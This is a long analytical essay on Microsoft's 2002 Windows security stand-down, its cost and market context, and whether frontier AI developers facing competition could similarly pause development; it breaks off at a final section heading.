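# Microsoft's 2002 security stand-down, its near-monopoly, and whether competing AI developers can afford to pause

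## The argument and what would have to be true for it to hold

In February 2002 Microsoft ordered its Windows engineers to stop writing new features and look for security flaws instead. The stand-down, as the company called it, occupied 8,500 engineers for almost two months and cost around $100 million, as Fisher (2002) reported in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*. The episode now comes up in arguments that if one of the world's largest software companies could stop work on its main product to make it safer, perhaps the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models could do the same. The usual reply is that Microsoft could stop only because it had almost no competitors, whereas AI developers have many.

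In its strongest form, the reply is that Microsoft could pause in 2002 because its customers had little choice but to stay. Almost everyone with a personal computer ran Windows, and leaving it meant replacing the computer, the programs and the habits that went with them, so Microsoft lost almost no customers by going two months without new features. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other leading AI companies lack that protection because their products are similar, their customers can leave, and their investors can back a competitor. Any one of them that stopped alone would lose customers and funding to the rest, so it cannot do what Microsoft did.

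The Daily Telegraph (2024) printed something close to this in a column on Microsoft's security troubles. The columnist recalled the 2002 shutdown and thought that the chances of a repeat "in the race to AI, seem remote". (The column also has Microsoft sending 85,000 employees on a training course, ten times the real number.)

The AI half of the argument has stronger support. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). They wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research; the blogger thezvi reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee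 Open Letter*. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, compared the situation to a game in which two parties would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Axios also reported that the signatories acknowledged that no lab "can afford" to slow down alone, which overstates what they signed. They described pressure not to slow down alone, not an inability to do so, and much of the dispute is about that difference.

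### What Microsoft sold and what AI developers sell

An operating system manages a computer's hardware and runs its other programs. Most people who bought Windows got it as part of a new PC rather than choosing it separately. The manufacturer installed it before the sale and charged one price for the whole machine, according to the *Findings of Fact* that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued in 1999 in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft. In June 2001, seven months before the stand-down, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), upheld the finding that Windows had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs, the standard kind. It also accepted the lower court's explanation of why that share lasted. Users want the system with the most programs, and Windows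 had more than 70,000. Programmers in turn write for the system with the most users, so a newcomer struggles to attract users or programmers, however good its product.

Such a position is a near-monopoly, in which one firm holds most of a market and its customers have few workable substitutes. Customers stay because of the switching cost, which is the money, time and compatibility they would give up by moving to a rival. For a Windows user switching to a Macintosh, the district court counted the price of a new computer, peripherals and programs, and the work of learning the system and replacing old files.

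In February 2002, Microsoft suspended development of Windows .NET Server, according to an analyst's note from that month, Cherry's *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (2002). Servers are the more powerful machines that supply data to networks of other computers, and the district court had excluded server systems from the market in which it found a monopoly. So the near-monopoly protected the company, but not necessarily the product whose development it suspended.

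A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Its product is general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The developer mostly sells subscriptions to individuals and metered access to businesses that build the model into their own software. The model usually runs in a data centre, so a customer who leaves doesn't have to replace a machine. Switching still takes some work, since a business may have tuned its instructions to one model and trained its staff on it. But some customers pay two or more competing suppliers at once, which economists call multi-homing, and they can shift work between them without signing a new contract. The equivalent for a Windows user was to keep a second operating system on the same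 PC, which the district court thought few people would want.

"Stopping" also needs a careful definition for AI, because making a model and selling it are separate activities. The developer first trains the model by running an enormous amount of computation over data, then refines it in post-training, tests it, and releases it to customers. A pause can apply to any of these stages.

Pausing a release hurts a developer immediately, because a finished model earns nothing while rivals sell theirs, whereas pausing training leaves customers with the product they already have, and any harm comes months later, when the successor is late. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 was a pause in training, and the stand-down was closer to that than to a withheld release, since Microsoft kept selling the existing Windows throughout. Training is also harder for outsiders to see. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*,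 Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that each choose how fast to advance. They find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### Three meanings of "only because"

People who say that Microsoft could stop only because of its near-monopoly may mean that the near-monopoly was necessary for the stand-down, that it was sufficient, or merely that it made the stand-down cheaper, and each claim needs different evidence.

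The argument holds only if a near-monopoly is necessary for a stand-down. One good counterexample would refute that as a general rule, such as a software firm with close rivals that survived a feature freeze (a set period without new features, spent on security or reliability) on a comparable scale. A possible counterexample is the Microsoft team behind .NET, the company's platform for building software. A few months before the Windows stand-down, the team paused development, took security training and looked for flaws, as a participant recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022). .NET had no near-monopoly and was competing with Java, from Sun Microsystems. But a defender of the argument can fairly reply that the whole company's profits supported the .NET team. A firm without such backing would be a better test.

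The history counts against the claim that a near-monopoly is sufficient for a stand-down. The district court found monopoly power on evidence from the 1990s, and Microsoft held no Windows stand-down in those years, so something besides market position must have changed by 2002. At most, the near-monopoly was enough to make a stand-down affordable. Even if the claim were true, it would do little to support the argument, because it would show only that firms protected from competition can stop, not whether unprotected firms can.

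On the remaining, more modest reading, Microsoft might have stopped even with a strong rival but would have lost more business by doing so. A counterexample doesn't refute this, since the firm that froze its features and survived may still have lost a lot of business. To refute it, someone would have to show either that the ease of leaving doesn't affect how many customers leave after a halt, or that hardly anyone would have left Microsoft over two months in any kind of market. The second possibility isn't absurd, since Windows 95 and Windows 98 came out three years apart and buyers were used to waiting.

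If companies in general need a near-monopoly to pause, then AI developers in close competition cannot pause, and the argument holds. If Microsoft's near-monopoly only made pausing easier, then a pause would harm AI developers more than it harmed Microsoft, and someone has to work out how much more and whether they could withstand it.

Either half of the argument could also be true without the other. Microsoft may have needed its near-monopoly, while AI developers have some other protection, such as a rich parent company or rivals too short of computing capacity to take on new customers. Or a firm with rivals could have survived a feature freeze in 2002, even though the same freeze would ruin an AI developer in a faster market. If a developer pauses unilaterally, whatever its rivals do, and keeps its customers and funding, the claim about AI fails regardless of what was true of Microsoft.

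### What a halt costs

A halt can cost a firm money in four ways. The firm pays directly for salaries, training and idle equipment. Revenue from the new product comes in later because its release is delayed. Some customers may switch to a rival during the halt and not come back. Capital may also become more expensive, as investors and lenders who think the firm has fallen behind ask for better terms or take their money elsewhere.

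Near-monopoly mainly reduces the number of customers a firm loses for good when it pauses. Engineers' time costs the same whether or not their employer has rivals. Even a firm with no rivals can see sales slip if buyers decide to wait, though this was probably a mild problem for Microsoft because most Windows licences were sold with new PCs, whose buyers took whatever version was current. But customers can leave for good only if they have an alternative. The district court concluded that Microsoft could significantly restrict its investment in innovation and still face no viable alternative to Windows for several years, much longer than the two-month stand-down.

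Fisher compared the $100 million with Microsoft's net income of more than $1.5 billion in a single quarter. A company that profitable can pay for a halt without raising capital. Some of the profit came from the near-monopoly, so market position also helped pay for the halt indirectly. But a rich company can still lose customers over a halt if it has many rivals, and a start-up with a unique product may run out of money even if it keeps every customer.

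The cost of capital may matter more for AI developers than it ever did for Microsoft. Axios called the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and a developer that pauses while it still has to raise money could be hurt by its investors' reaction before it loses any customers. Competition would be part of the reason, since investors worry about falling behind rivals. But much of the harm would come from depending on outside money, and a developer with a large income of its own could avoid that harm without having anything like a monopoly.

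### Being able to stop and wanting to

Even if a near-monopoly can afford to pause, it may have less reason to than a firm whose customers can easily leave. The switching costs that keep customers in place during a two-month halt also keep them in place through years of bad security.

*CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 paper, attributes the prevalence of security flaws in Microsoft's products to its monopoly power. Two decades later, in *Microsoft and Security Incentives*, Schneier (2024) quoted A. J. Grotto, a former White House cyber policy official, who argued similarly that Microsoft responds to market incentives, and that these stay too weak unless its customers "might want to look elsewhere". If these critics are right, the near-monopoly helps explain both why Microsoft could afford to pause in 2002 and why it had so many flaws to look for.

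The courts were less sure that a monopolist neglects its product. The district court thought Microsoft had good reasons to innovate aggressively, because better software would draw more people to PCs and delay the arrival of a serious competitor. The appeals court agreed that even monopolists have reason to invest in research and development. This seems right, but it is a reason to improve what buyers notice, and buyers notice features more readily than the absence of flaws.

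Competition is similarly weak at encouraging developers to prevent rare catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, argues that fierce competition should lead developers to spend considerably on preventing many types of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. The paper makes an exception for rare catastrophes, because spending to prevent them brings no reliable advantage over rivals. A developer with close competitors thus has a commercial reason to fix a model that embarrasses its customers, but a much weaker one to stop over a disaster that has never happened. Still, rivalry needn't remove the motive to stop altogether. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and when the hazard is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, even though each firm cares only about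 its own profit.

### What evidence about one event can settle

The argument that Microsoft could pause in 2002 only because of its near-monopoly implies that it could not have done so if it had faced a strong rival in operating systems. That situation never occurred, so all the evidence is indirect.

Memos and recollections from inside Microsoft can show what managers were thinking about, including whether they considered rivals. They reveal little about constraints that nobody felt, because people seldom write those down. Market shares and accounts measure how much the company stood to lose, but they don't show that anyone based a decision on it. Economic theory can give the direction of an effect under stated assumptions, but rarely its size.

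Feature freezes at other firms are the best test of whether a firm needs a near-monopoly to pause. But firms that considered a freeze and didn't dare don't announce it, so the known cases overrepresent firms that could withstand one. Statistical studies can reduce this bias by comparing many firms, but their results are averages, which may not apply to a firm as unusual as Microsoft was in 2002.

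The AI pauses of 2026 bear directly on the claim about developers, but they are only months old, and customers and investors may take longer to react. Developers' own statements are the hardest evidence to assess. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" know the pressure firsthand, but they were also asking for government help, a request that is more persuasive if no company can act alone.

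## What the record of 2002 shows

### From the worms to the plan

Two computer worms, programs that copy themselves across a network, led to the stand-down. Microsoft learned of the first, Code Red, on 13 July 2001, and within two weeks it had infected more than 300,000 Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. It hit businesses that ran Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's software for hosting websites. The second, Nimda, came in September. Security incidents in those years generated so many calls that Microsoft had to bus engineers to its customer support centre, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Untold Story Behind Security Development Lifecycle*.

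Microsoft already had a small group, the Secure Windows Initiative, to keep flaws out of its products. At first, two or three people were supposed to review all the code in Windows and report the bugs. Steve Lipner took over the group in 2001. About ten years later, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, he called that arrangement "a completely naive approach". After the worms, Microsoft gave customers tools for securing their existing systems, but Lipner regarded that as a short-term response.

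The Windows stand-down was modeled on a smaller pause that the .NET team had made in late 2001. In September 2002 Lipner told David Stevenson of CODE Magazine that the .NET pause had involved between one and two thousand people. Windows had close to nine thousand people and much more code, some of it old. Glenn Pittaway, another Microsoft security manager, recalled in SecurityWeek that colleagues first thought it "a ridiculous idea" to try the same with Windows because of its size.

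Accounts differ on who approved the plan and when. In 2002 Lipner said that his group drew up a plan and schedule in December 2001 and got agreement "up through pretty senior levels". In the later interview he remembered pitching the idea to his boss and a vice president. He recalled that nobody ever said yes or no, until "we're suddenly shutting down Windows". TechSpective's *The business world owes a lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (2014), based on interviews with several participants, places the decision after a memo that Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent on 15 January 2002. The December date is more likely, because Lipner gave it within a year of the events and Gates's memo already promised a review of Windows.

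According to *Programming Windows*, the security firm eEye announced on December 20 that an attacker could take control of any standard installation of Windows XP over a network, less than two months after XP went on sale. Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, traced the whole initiative to how Jim Allchin, the executive in charge of Windows, reacted to this flaw. Lipner attributes the plan to the worms and the .NET pause, so the XP flaw probably added urgency to a plan already under way.

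Gates sent his memo to every employee, and The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it in full. He set a goal of "Trustworthy Computing", meaning computers as dependable as electricity, water and telephones, and wrote that when features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security". He said the Windows division would hold "similarly intensive reviews" to the one that the team behind Visual Studio .NET, Microsoft's programming tools, had carried out in December, but he didn't order anyone to stop work.

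### Two months without new features

In the last week of January, about four trainers taught all 8,500 people who contributed to Windows how to write secure code. They filled a 950-seat room twice a day for five days, according to Neowin's *Microsoft briefly stopped Windows development in February 2002 to focus on security*. Developers, testers and program managers (who design the features) each had their own course. Afterwards, every team had to write a plan for reviewing its part of Windows, including how it would know when it had finished. The organisers had more than 70 of these plans by 7 February, according to *Microsoft developers feel Windows pain* (Lemos, 2002).

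Work on new features stopped on 1 February. The teams started with threat modelling, in which engineers list the ways someone could attack a component and check that something blocks each of them. They used the results to decide what to review first, based on how exposed a component was and how badly it could go wrong. Sample code got the highest priority because outside programmers copy it into their own products, even though it doesn't run as part of Windows.

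Developers then reviewed the code. The organisers had built a database to make sure an individual developer signed off on every file in Windows. Testers attacked the product, and program managers looked for features they could switch off or run with fewer privileges. Michael Howard, a trainer who managed the Secure Windows Initiative's programme, told Lemos that if fewer than 90 percent of users needed a feature, its manager had to give a good reason for leaving it on by default.

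Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that the stand-down was chaotic and that people don't talk about this. He said the organisers were "one step ahead of the developers at every turn" and their threat-modelling methods were "immature and pretty awful". He said one of their biggest mistakes was trying to turn every developer into a penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems to find their weak points, because most developers are not good at it.

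Microsoft had planned for the stand-down to last 30 days. Gates told customers in an e-mail of 18 July 2002 that it took nearly twice that long; the full text is on a Linux users' mailing list, KCLUG (2002). This fits Lipner's dates of 1 February to the end of March, a span of 59 days. Thurrott gave 10 to 12 weeks, without dates. He may have been counting the training and some of the later repairs, but the participants agree on two months, the figure also given in *Inside the Windows security push* (Howard and Lipner, 2003).

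The overrun suggests that the delay didn't worry Microsoft much. Its managers had agreed to a month, and when the month ran out they took another instead of sending the engineers back to their features. By the end of March the teams had changed some designs and had started to fix the flaws they had found, but they did the rest of the fixing and testing as part of ordinary development during 2002.

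### What stopped

Microsoft's divisions took turns to stop writing code in 2002, and the Windows division's turn was in February and March. A company spokeswoman said in February that each division would stop for about a month, according to IT World Canada. Early reports gave the impression that all of Microsoft had stopped at the same time.

The next full release due from that division was Windows .NET Server, which went on sale in 2003 as Windows Server 2003. The desktop version, Windows XP, had shipped on 25 October 2001. According to Thurrott, Microsoft also halted work on the next service packs (bundles of fixes) for XP and the older Windows 2000. XP and the new server shared the same source code, so the review covered both, and many of the resulting changes reached users in XP's first service pack. XP's successor, code-named Longhorn, was still in early internal builds.

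This timing made the stand-down much less commercially damaging than it might have been. Anyone who bought a PC in February 2002 got Windows XP, then four months old, just as they would have without a stand-down. A halt in the spring of 2001, when XP was a few months from release and manufacturers were planning their autumn PCs around it, would have been a far harder test of Microsoft's market position. The record therefore can't show that the company could have stopped at any time.

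Other teams followed between March and July. Those responsible for Visual Studio .NET, Office, the database SQL Server, the e-mail system Exchange Server and the online-shop software Commerce Server each stopped development for one to two months, and Lipner complained to Stevenson that the press had missed this. SQL Server competed with Oracle's database. Oracle's chief security officer, Mary Ann Davidson, told Lemos in February that the security effort was good for the industry, though she compared changing a corporate culture to turning a battleship. Microsoft was willing to halt SQL Server despite this serious rival, but the product, like .NET, had the backing of a very profitable company.

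### The effect on the server's release

Windows .NET Server was already late when the stand-down began. Microsoft had hoped to ship it by the end of 2001, but in October of that year moved it to the first half of 2002 (Galli, 2001, *Microsofts .Net Server Line Pushed to 2002*). On 28 February 2002, four weeks into the stand-down, the company moved it again, to the second half of the year (Galli, 2002, *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server--Again*). Three weeks earlier, executives had told Lemos that their schedules already allowed for the security work.

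More delays followed. In April Allchin told a conference of hardware engineers that the server would be generally available in 2003 (Directions on Microsoft, 2002). Another Microsoft official later gave mid-2003 as the target and called the date "totally security driven" (IT World Canada, *Windows .Net Server now due in mid-2003*, 2002). By November the target was April 2003 (BetaNews, *Microsoft Delays .NET Server, Ships 'Everett' Final Beta*, 2002), and Microsoft launched the server on 24 April 2003. That was almost ten months after the end of June 2002, the latest date allowed by the schedule in force when the stand-down began.

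It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the stand-down. When Microsoft announced the February delay, it named security as one reason, but its product manager, Bob O'Brien, said the extra time was mainly for tuning performance, according to AccessWDUN. Tom Bittman, an analyst at the research firm Gartner who had just visited the company, told IT World Canada that Microsoft was also struggling to settle the design of .NET. Cherry (2002), in *Windows .NET Server Delayed*, likewise suspected other development problems. The halt accounts for about two months. The repairs it led to must account for some of the rest, but nobody has published a breakdown, so someone who wanted to exaggerate the delay caused by security work could attribute nearly all ten months to it.

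The delay doesn't seem to have bothered customers much. Scott Bekker, in MCPmag's *News Analysis* (2002), called the server an incremental release and reported that many in the industry thought Microsoft was pushing customers to upgrade too soon after Windows 2000. Anyone who needed the new .NET software could install it on a Windows 2000 server. Bittman thought the changes were so small that if Windows 2000 was version 5 under Microsoft's older numbering, the new server would be 5.1.

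A delay to a product that few customers are waiting for does a company little harm in any kind of market. This is some evidence that Microsoft could have stopped for two months even with stronger competition. But customers may have been relaxed about the delay partly because moving their servers to another system was so difficult.

### What it cost

Two Microsoft executives gave similar figures for the direct cost but different figures for the number of people involved. In his July e-mail, Gates put the cost at more than $100 million, with the work of more than 8,500 engineers on hold. *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, 2002) gave the figure as "at least $100 million". David Thompson, the vice president in charge of Windows server products, also said $100 million, but he told a conference in Barcelona that close to 5,000 people had spent all of February and March on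 security, according to NT Compatible's summary of his talk.

Gates's figures come to about $11,800 per engineer for the two months, or roughly $71,000 a year. Thompson's come to $20,000, or $120,000 a year, which is a more plausible cost of employing a software engineer in 2002, including benefits and office space.

The two accounts are compatible if Thompson was describing only his own server group and Gates was giving a minimum for the whole Windows effort. If the other 3,500 engineers cost as much per person as Thompson's, the total would be around $170 million, which is still "more than $100 million". Alternatively, many of the 8,500 may have taken the training but spent only part of the two months on the review. Fisher instead read Gates's figure as six months of spending on security, most of it due to the halt in coding. These accounts support only a rough estimate that the stand-down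 cost about $100 million in staff time, and possibly a good deal more.

None of these figures includes lost or postponed sales. Thompson mentioned delays to product schedules as a further cost, without quantifying them, and expected other product teams to face similar costs. At the server's launch in April 2003, Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, spoke of a $200 million investment in Trustworthy Computing, according to MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003). That was the budget of a wider programme, so it doesn't measure what the two months cost.

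### Why Microsoft's people said they stopped

At the time, Microsoft's representatives mostly talked about the harm to customers. Richard Purcell, who ran its corporate privacy office, said in February that Gates was "really annoyed" by the pain computing had caused people, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft is spending February squashing bugs, making amends* (2002). In his July e-mail, Gates wrote that customers were worried about security and their personal data, and wanted assurance that the industry took these concerns seriously.

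Gates gave more commercial reasons when he wrote to his own staff. His memo opens with .NET, the new platform he had made the company's direction two years before. Unless it was trustworthy, he wrote, people "simply won't be willing" or able to use it. He added that a flaw in any single product now damaged customers' opinion of the whole company. He was less worried that people would abandon Windows than that they wouldn't buy the company's next products, where they had a choice because .NET was competing with Java.

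The later recollections focus more on embarrassment. Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that there had been "a lot of customer upset" and that doing nothing was not acceptable to people who took pride in their work. His group chose to halt work on Windows because it "couldn't think of anything better". In Microsoft's 2022 anniversary collection, Howard recalled that the worms had led some customers to rethink their use of IIS. TechSpective adds that Gartner had publicly urged customers to stop using IIS, and lists this among the reasons Gates reconsidered how Microsoft wrote software.

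These remarks about IIS are the closest anyone comes to naming competition as a cause, and they don't support the argument that Microsoft stopped because it was sheltered from competition. If customers were considering switching to another company's web server, competition was one of the reasons to stop.

Nobody in these documents says that a lack of rivals made it safe for Microsoft to stop. Gates's memo mentions Linux and Unix once, in a list of systems in which people kept finding security problems. The early objection that Pittaway remembered was about size. According to Lemos, Ballmer promised to delay a product rather than ship it with security holes, and attached no condition about what competitors might do in the meantime.

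### How far to trust these accounts

This silence about rivals is weak evidence, since a defender of the argument would also expect it from a company too secure to think about them. A memo from early 2002 that weighed the server's delay against sales lost to a rival would be better evidence, but none of the participants cites one.

Nearly all the witnesses worked for Microsoft and had reasons to make the episode look good. Gates's July e-mail went to more than a million subscribers to the company's newsletters, and he cited the $100 million to show them he was serious. A large sum spent on engineers' time suited that purpose, while an estimate of lost sales would have interested mainly investors and competitors. Outsiders were suspicious from the start. The Register, introducing the memo, wondered whether it was "another PR smokescreen".

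Many of the recollections date from 2012 or later, when it was clear that the stand-down had done the company no lasting harm. Microsoft had by then turned its methods into a permanent process for writing secure software, the Security Development Lifecycle, and was promoting it to other firms. People looking back on a success tend to forget how risky it seemed. Lipner is a partial exception, since his later account makes the decision sound more chaotic than his 2002 account, which described it as a plan with senior approval. But in the later account he was recalling a meeting from a decade earlier.

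The accounts also contain almost nothing about alternatives. Microsoft could have stopped only the teams that handled network traffic, staggered the review across Windows as it did across its divisions, or shipped the server on time and repaired it afterwards. Lipner's remark that his group couldn't think of anything better suggests that it discussed other options, but he didn't say what they were or why it dropped them. If managers turned down a less disruptive plan, that would show how little they feared a delay. If they never looked for one, the stand-down may have been more a hurried response to a bad year than a calculated risk.

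## How sheltered Microsoft was, in market and financial figures

The participants did not mention rivals, which leaves open whether rivals could have hurt Microsoft. Market shares and financial accounts are better evidence. They support different conclusions for Windows on the desktop and Windows on servers, the product whose release was delayed.

### Why desktop customers stayed

The market research firm IDC estimated that Windows made up 93.8% of the operating systems shipped for personal computers in 2002, up from 93.2% in 2001 (Bekker, 2003, *IDC*). Apple's Mac OS had 2.9%, and Linux, a free system that volunteers develop, had 2.8%. The antitrust court's figure of 95% is slightly higher because it left out the Macintosh.

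The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia used the term "applications barrier to entry" for the cycle that kept both programs and users on Windows. Part of the barrier was the cost of adapting a program to a second operating system, which a software company recovers only if that system already has many users.

IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to overcome the applications barrier. Its OS/2 Warp, launched in late 1994, had about 2,500 programs and 10% of the market at its peak, but in 1996 IBM stopped asking software companies to write for it. Apple had more than 12,000 programs and still couldn't draw many people away from Windows. The Cato Institute's *Microsoft's Applications Barrier to Entry* disputes the court's reliance on a count of 70,000 Windows programs, but IBM's and Apple's experiences are evidence of a barrier whatever the right count is.

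Microsoft was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year to get software companies to write for Windows. The court thought that even if Microsoft stopped this spending, a competitor would need years to build up enough programs and users.

Most desktop customers weren't waiting for new features. According to Cherry (2002), in *Security Push Continues*, Craig Mundie, one of Microsoft's chief technology officers, said late in 2002 that more people were running Windows 95 and 98 than the newer versions. People who had kept the same system for four years or more were unlikely to leave over a two-month halt. But Microsoft was also competing with its own old products, and a much longer halt would have given these customers even less reason to upgrade.

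### The antitrust case during the stand-down

By early 2002 an appeals court had upheld the finding that Microsoft held a monopoly but reversed an order to split the company in two, and the courts had not yet settled on a remedy. The Justice Department and nine states agreed to a milder settlement in November 2001, while nine other states and the District of Columbia sought stricter terms, according to Openlaw's *The Microsoft Case*. Their demands included requiring Microsoft to adapt its Office programs to other operating systems, according to Fox News' *Key dates in the antitrust case against Microsoft Corp*. That change would have lowered the applications barrier, but it would have taken more than two months to do so.

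The antitrust case was active while the engineers were reviewing code. On 8 February *March antitrust hearing set* (Las Vegas Sun, 2002) reported that the judge was planning a hearing on whether the settlement served the public interest. On 6 March Microsoft and the Justice Department, now on the same side, defended the settlement in court (Taft, 2002, *Microsoft, DOJ Defend Settlement*). Sun Microsystems filed its own antitrust suit two days later, and hearings on the other states' demands began before the end of the month.

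The litigation is another reason not to read much into what Microsoft's managers wrote, or didn't write, about competition. No executive would have wanted the states to find a memo saying that a halt was safe because customers couldn't leave. The litigation is also a reason to discount Microsoft's *Form 10-K for the fiscal year ended June 30, 2002* (2002), the annual filing for investors, which describes "formidable competition" in every part of the business. Companies routinely warn investors about competition, and Microsoft was also arguing in court that it needed only mild restraints.

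### Servers, where customers had alternatives

Outside estimates confirm that Microsoft faced real competition in servers. IDC's first figures for 2001 gave Windows 49% of new server operating systems and Linux 25.7%. Novell's NetWare had 11.7%, and Unix, a family of systems sold by Sun, IBM and others, had 11.6%, according to Bekker (2002), in *IDC*. IDC later raised Windows' 2001 share to 50.5%. For 2002, it put Windows at 55.1%, Linux at 23.1%, Unix at 11% and NetWare at 9.9%.

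IDC called Windows "dominant" on these numbers, meaning that it had more than half the market or more than twice the share of its nearest competitor, which is far short of 94%. The count also overstates Windows's share, because it includes only paid licences and anyone could install Linux for free. The Register's *Windows, Linux gain in server sales, but what about 'free'?* (2003) criticised this weakness. Each licence also counts once, whether it runs an office printer or a bank, while Microsoft told investors that several competitors had bigger sales and more installed machines in large companies' systems.

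Microsoft was further behind in web servers, the programs that send pages to people's browsers. Its server, IIS, came with Windows and trailed Apache, the market leader, which was free. Each month Netcraft, a British firm, contacted every website it could find and recorded which server each one used. The table gives shares of active sites, a count meant to leave out the millions of registered addresses with nothing on them.

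| Netcraft survey | What was happening | Microsoft | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | Nimda spreads, two months after Code Red | 30.0% | 60.9% |
| November 2001 | Gartner's advice is two months old | 26.4% | 61.9% |
| February 2002 | Stand-down begins | 26.1% | 65.2% |
| April 2002 | Stand-down has just ended | 27.2% | 64.4% |
| April 2003 | Delayed server goes on sale | 25.2% | 66.2% |
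| December 2003 | Eight months after the launch | 22.9% | 69.1% |

Counting sites understates Microsoft's hold on business customers, because companies that hosted many small sites on one machine mostly used Unix or Linux, which inflated Apache's share. *Netcraft Web Server Survey Results for September Out* (Webster, 2001) reported that Windows ran on 49.6% of the computers hosting websites in September 2001. Linux Today's *The January 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey is out* (2001) reported that Microsoft had 49% of sites that handled encrypted transactions in January of that year.

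### Whether customers left after the worms

In September 2001 Gartner analyst John Pescatore told companies hit by both Code Red and Nimda to "immediately investigate alternatives" to Microsoft's web server, IIS, such as Apache or iPlanet, a web server from Sun and Netscape. Pescatore admitted that these had security problems too, but said that fixes for IIS arrived "almost weekly" and that installing them raised its total cost, according to Bekker (2001), in *Gartner*. This advice was narrower than later accounts suggest, since it applied only to firms hit by both worms and told them only to look into leaving. But Gartner also recommended holding off on .NET products that relied on IIS, as The Register's *Ditch Microsoft IIS now, says Gartner* (2001) reported.

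Competitors moved quickly. iPlanet cut its price for customers who switched from IIS, and Zeus, a smaller rival, promoted its server as a secure screen to put in front of an existing IIS site. Microsoft took the threat seriously. *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) reports that within weeks the company's Windows division was reviewing its security programmes and holding conference calls with key customers around the world.

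Few customers left Microsoft's web server, IIS, after the Code Red worm. *Netcraft Web server survey September* (Smith, 2001) reported that IIS had disappeared from 80,000 internet addresses, but only about 2,000 of those were running a competing server by September. Most owners had apparently taken their sites down or blocked outside access. A month later, *October 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey* (Prettejohn, 2001) reported that 131,417 sites had moved from IIS, nearly all to Apache. That was about 1.5% of the 8.9 million sites then using Microsoft's software. It's a lot for one month, but Netcraft didn't say how many sites had moved to IIS.

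Microsoft's share of active sites did fall by 3.6 points between September and November. Netcraft (2001) attributed the fall to Homestead, a company that offered free websites on Microsoft's software and had locked out users who wouldn't pay, although it looks like a response to Gartner. Baseline (2002) concluded that users had "shunned" Gartner's advice, citing a recovery to 30.75% by December, but that figure includes empty addresses. Microsoft's share of active sites was 26.6% at the end of the year.

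Inertia was probably the main reason customers stayed. In Computerworld New Zealand's *Survey*, Mike Prettejohn of Netcraft attributed their staying more to psychology than to technology, but added that moving to Unix would take considerable effort for any site that built its pages on demand instead of storing them. Switching therefore took effort even though customers had a free and popular alternative that Gartner was telling them to consider. The number of rivals in a market is a poor measure of how many customers a halt would drive away.

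### Whether the delay cost Microsoft server customers

The stand-down therefore delayed a product with serious competitors, the server version of Windows. Within Microsoft, this is the closest thing to a test of the argument that only a near-monopoly can stop safely. If the argument is right, the server business should have suffered.

It's hard to find any damage in sales. Windows' share of server shipments rose 4.6 percentage points in 2002. In the three months to September, the first quarter in which the new server was overdue, revenue from server operating systems was 14% higher than a year earlier, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft* (2002). From July 2002 to June 2003, a period that covers almost all of the ten-month delay, revenue in the company's Server and Tools division rose 16%, to $6.5 billion, according to Microsoft's *Note 21-Segment Information* (2003). The division's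 operating income rose 31%.

A new licensing scheme, Licensing 6.0, helped shelter Microsoft. It let business customers pay in advance for the right to any new version released during their contract, and a customer who has already paid can't withhold the money because the next version is late. Many bought in 2002 to prepare for the scheme, and IDC analyst Al Gillen credited it for much of the growth in Windows revenue. But customers disliked the scheme, and Microsoft's licensing was the third most common reason given by those who chose Linux. The good sales of 2002 may therefore have concealed some lasting damage, though this would have come from the price of the software rather than the halt.

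During an earlier delay, in 1998 and 1999, Microsoft's share of server shipments stayed at 37% while the industry waited for Windows 2000. It rose to 41% in the year Windows 2000 came out and passed 50% the year after. This suggests that a late server release slows Microsoft's growth, but existing customers mostly wait. The lost growth may have been substantial in 1999, when many people wanted the new system, but it was probably small in 2002, when few wanted the delayed Windows Server 2003. Three months after its launch, Windows Server 2003 ran only 88,400 of the 4.7 million active sites on Microsoft software, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly 100,000 Active Web Sites Built on Windows Server 2003* (2003).

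The web figures are less favourable. Microsoft's share of active sites rose by one percentage point during the stand-down. Its sales staff were evidently still at work, since *April 2002 Netcraft Web Server Survey* (Prettejohn, 2002) reported that Microsoft had persuaded two large domain registrars, which control huge numbers of addresses, to switch to its software. But over the following year, while the new server was late, Microsoft's share fell by two points, as its active sites grew by 3% and Apache's by 14%.

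The timing of this decline doesn't fit the explanation a defender of the argument could give, that Microsoft lost share because it stopped work in a contested market. If customers had been leaving because the new server was late, the decline should have slowed once they could buy it. Netcraft's *January 2004 Web Server Survey* (2004) shows Microsoft down another two points by December 2003. Apache was free and had released its own new version in April 2002, which is probably enough to explain the decline.

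### What the desktop earned

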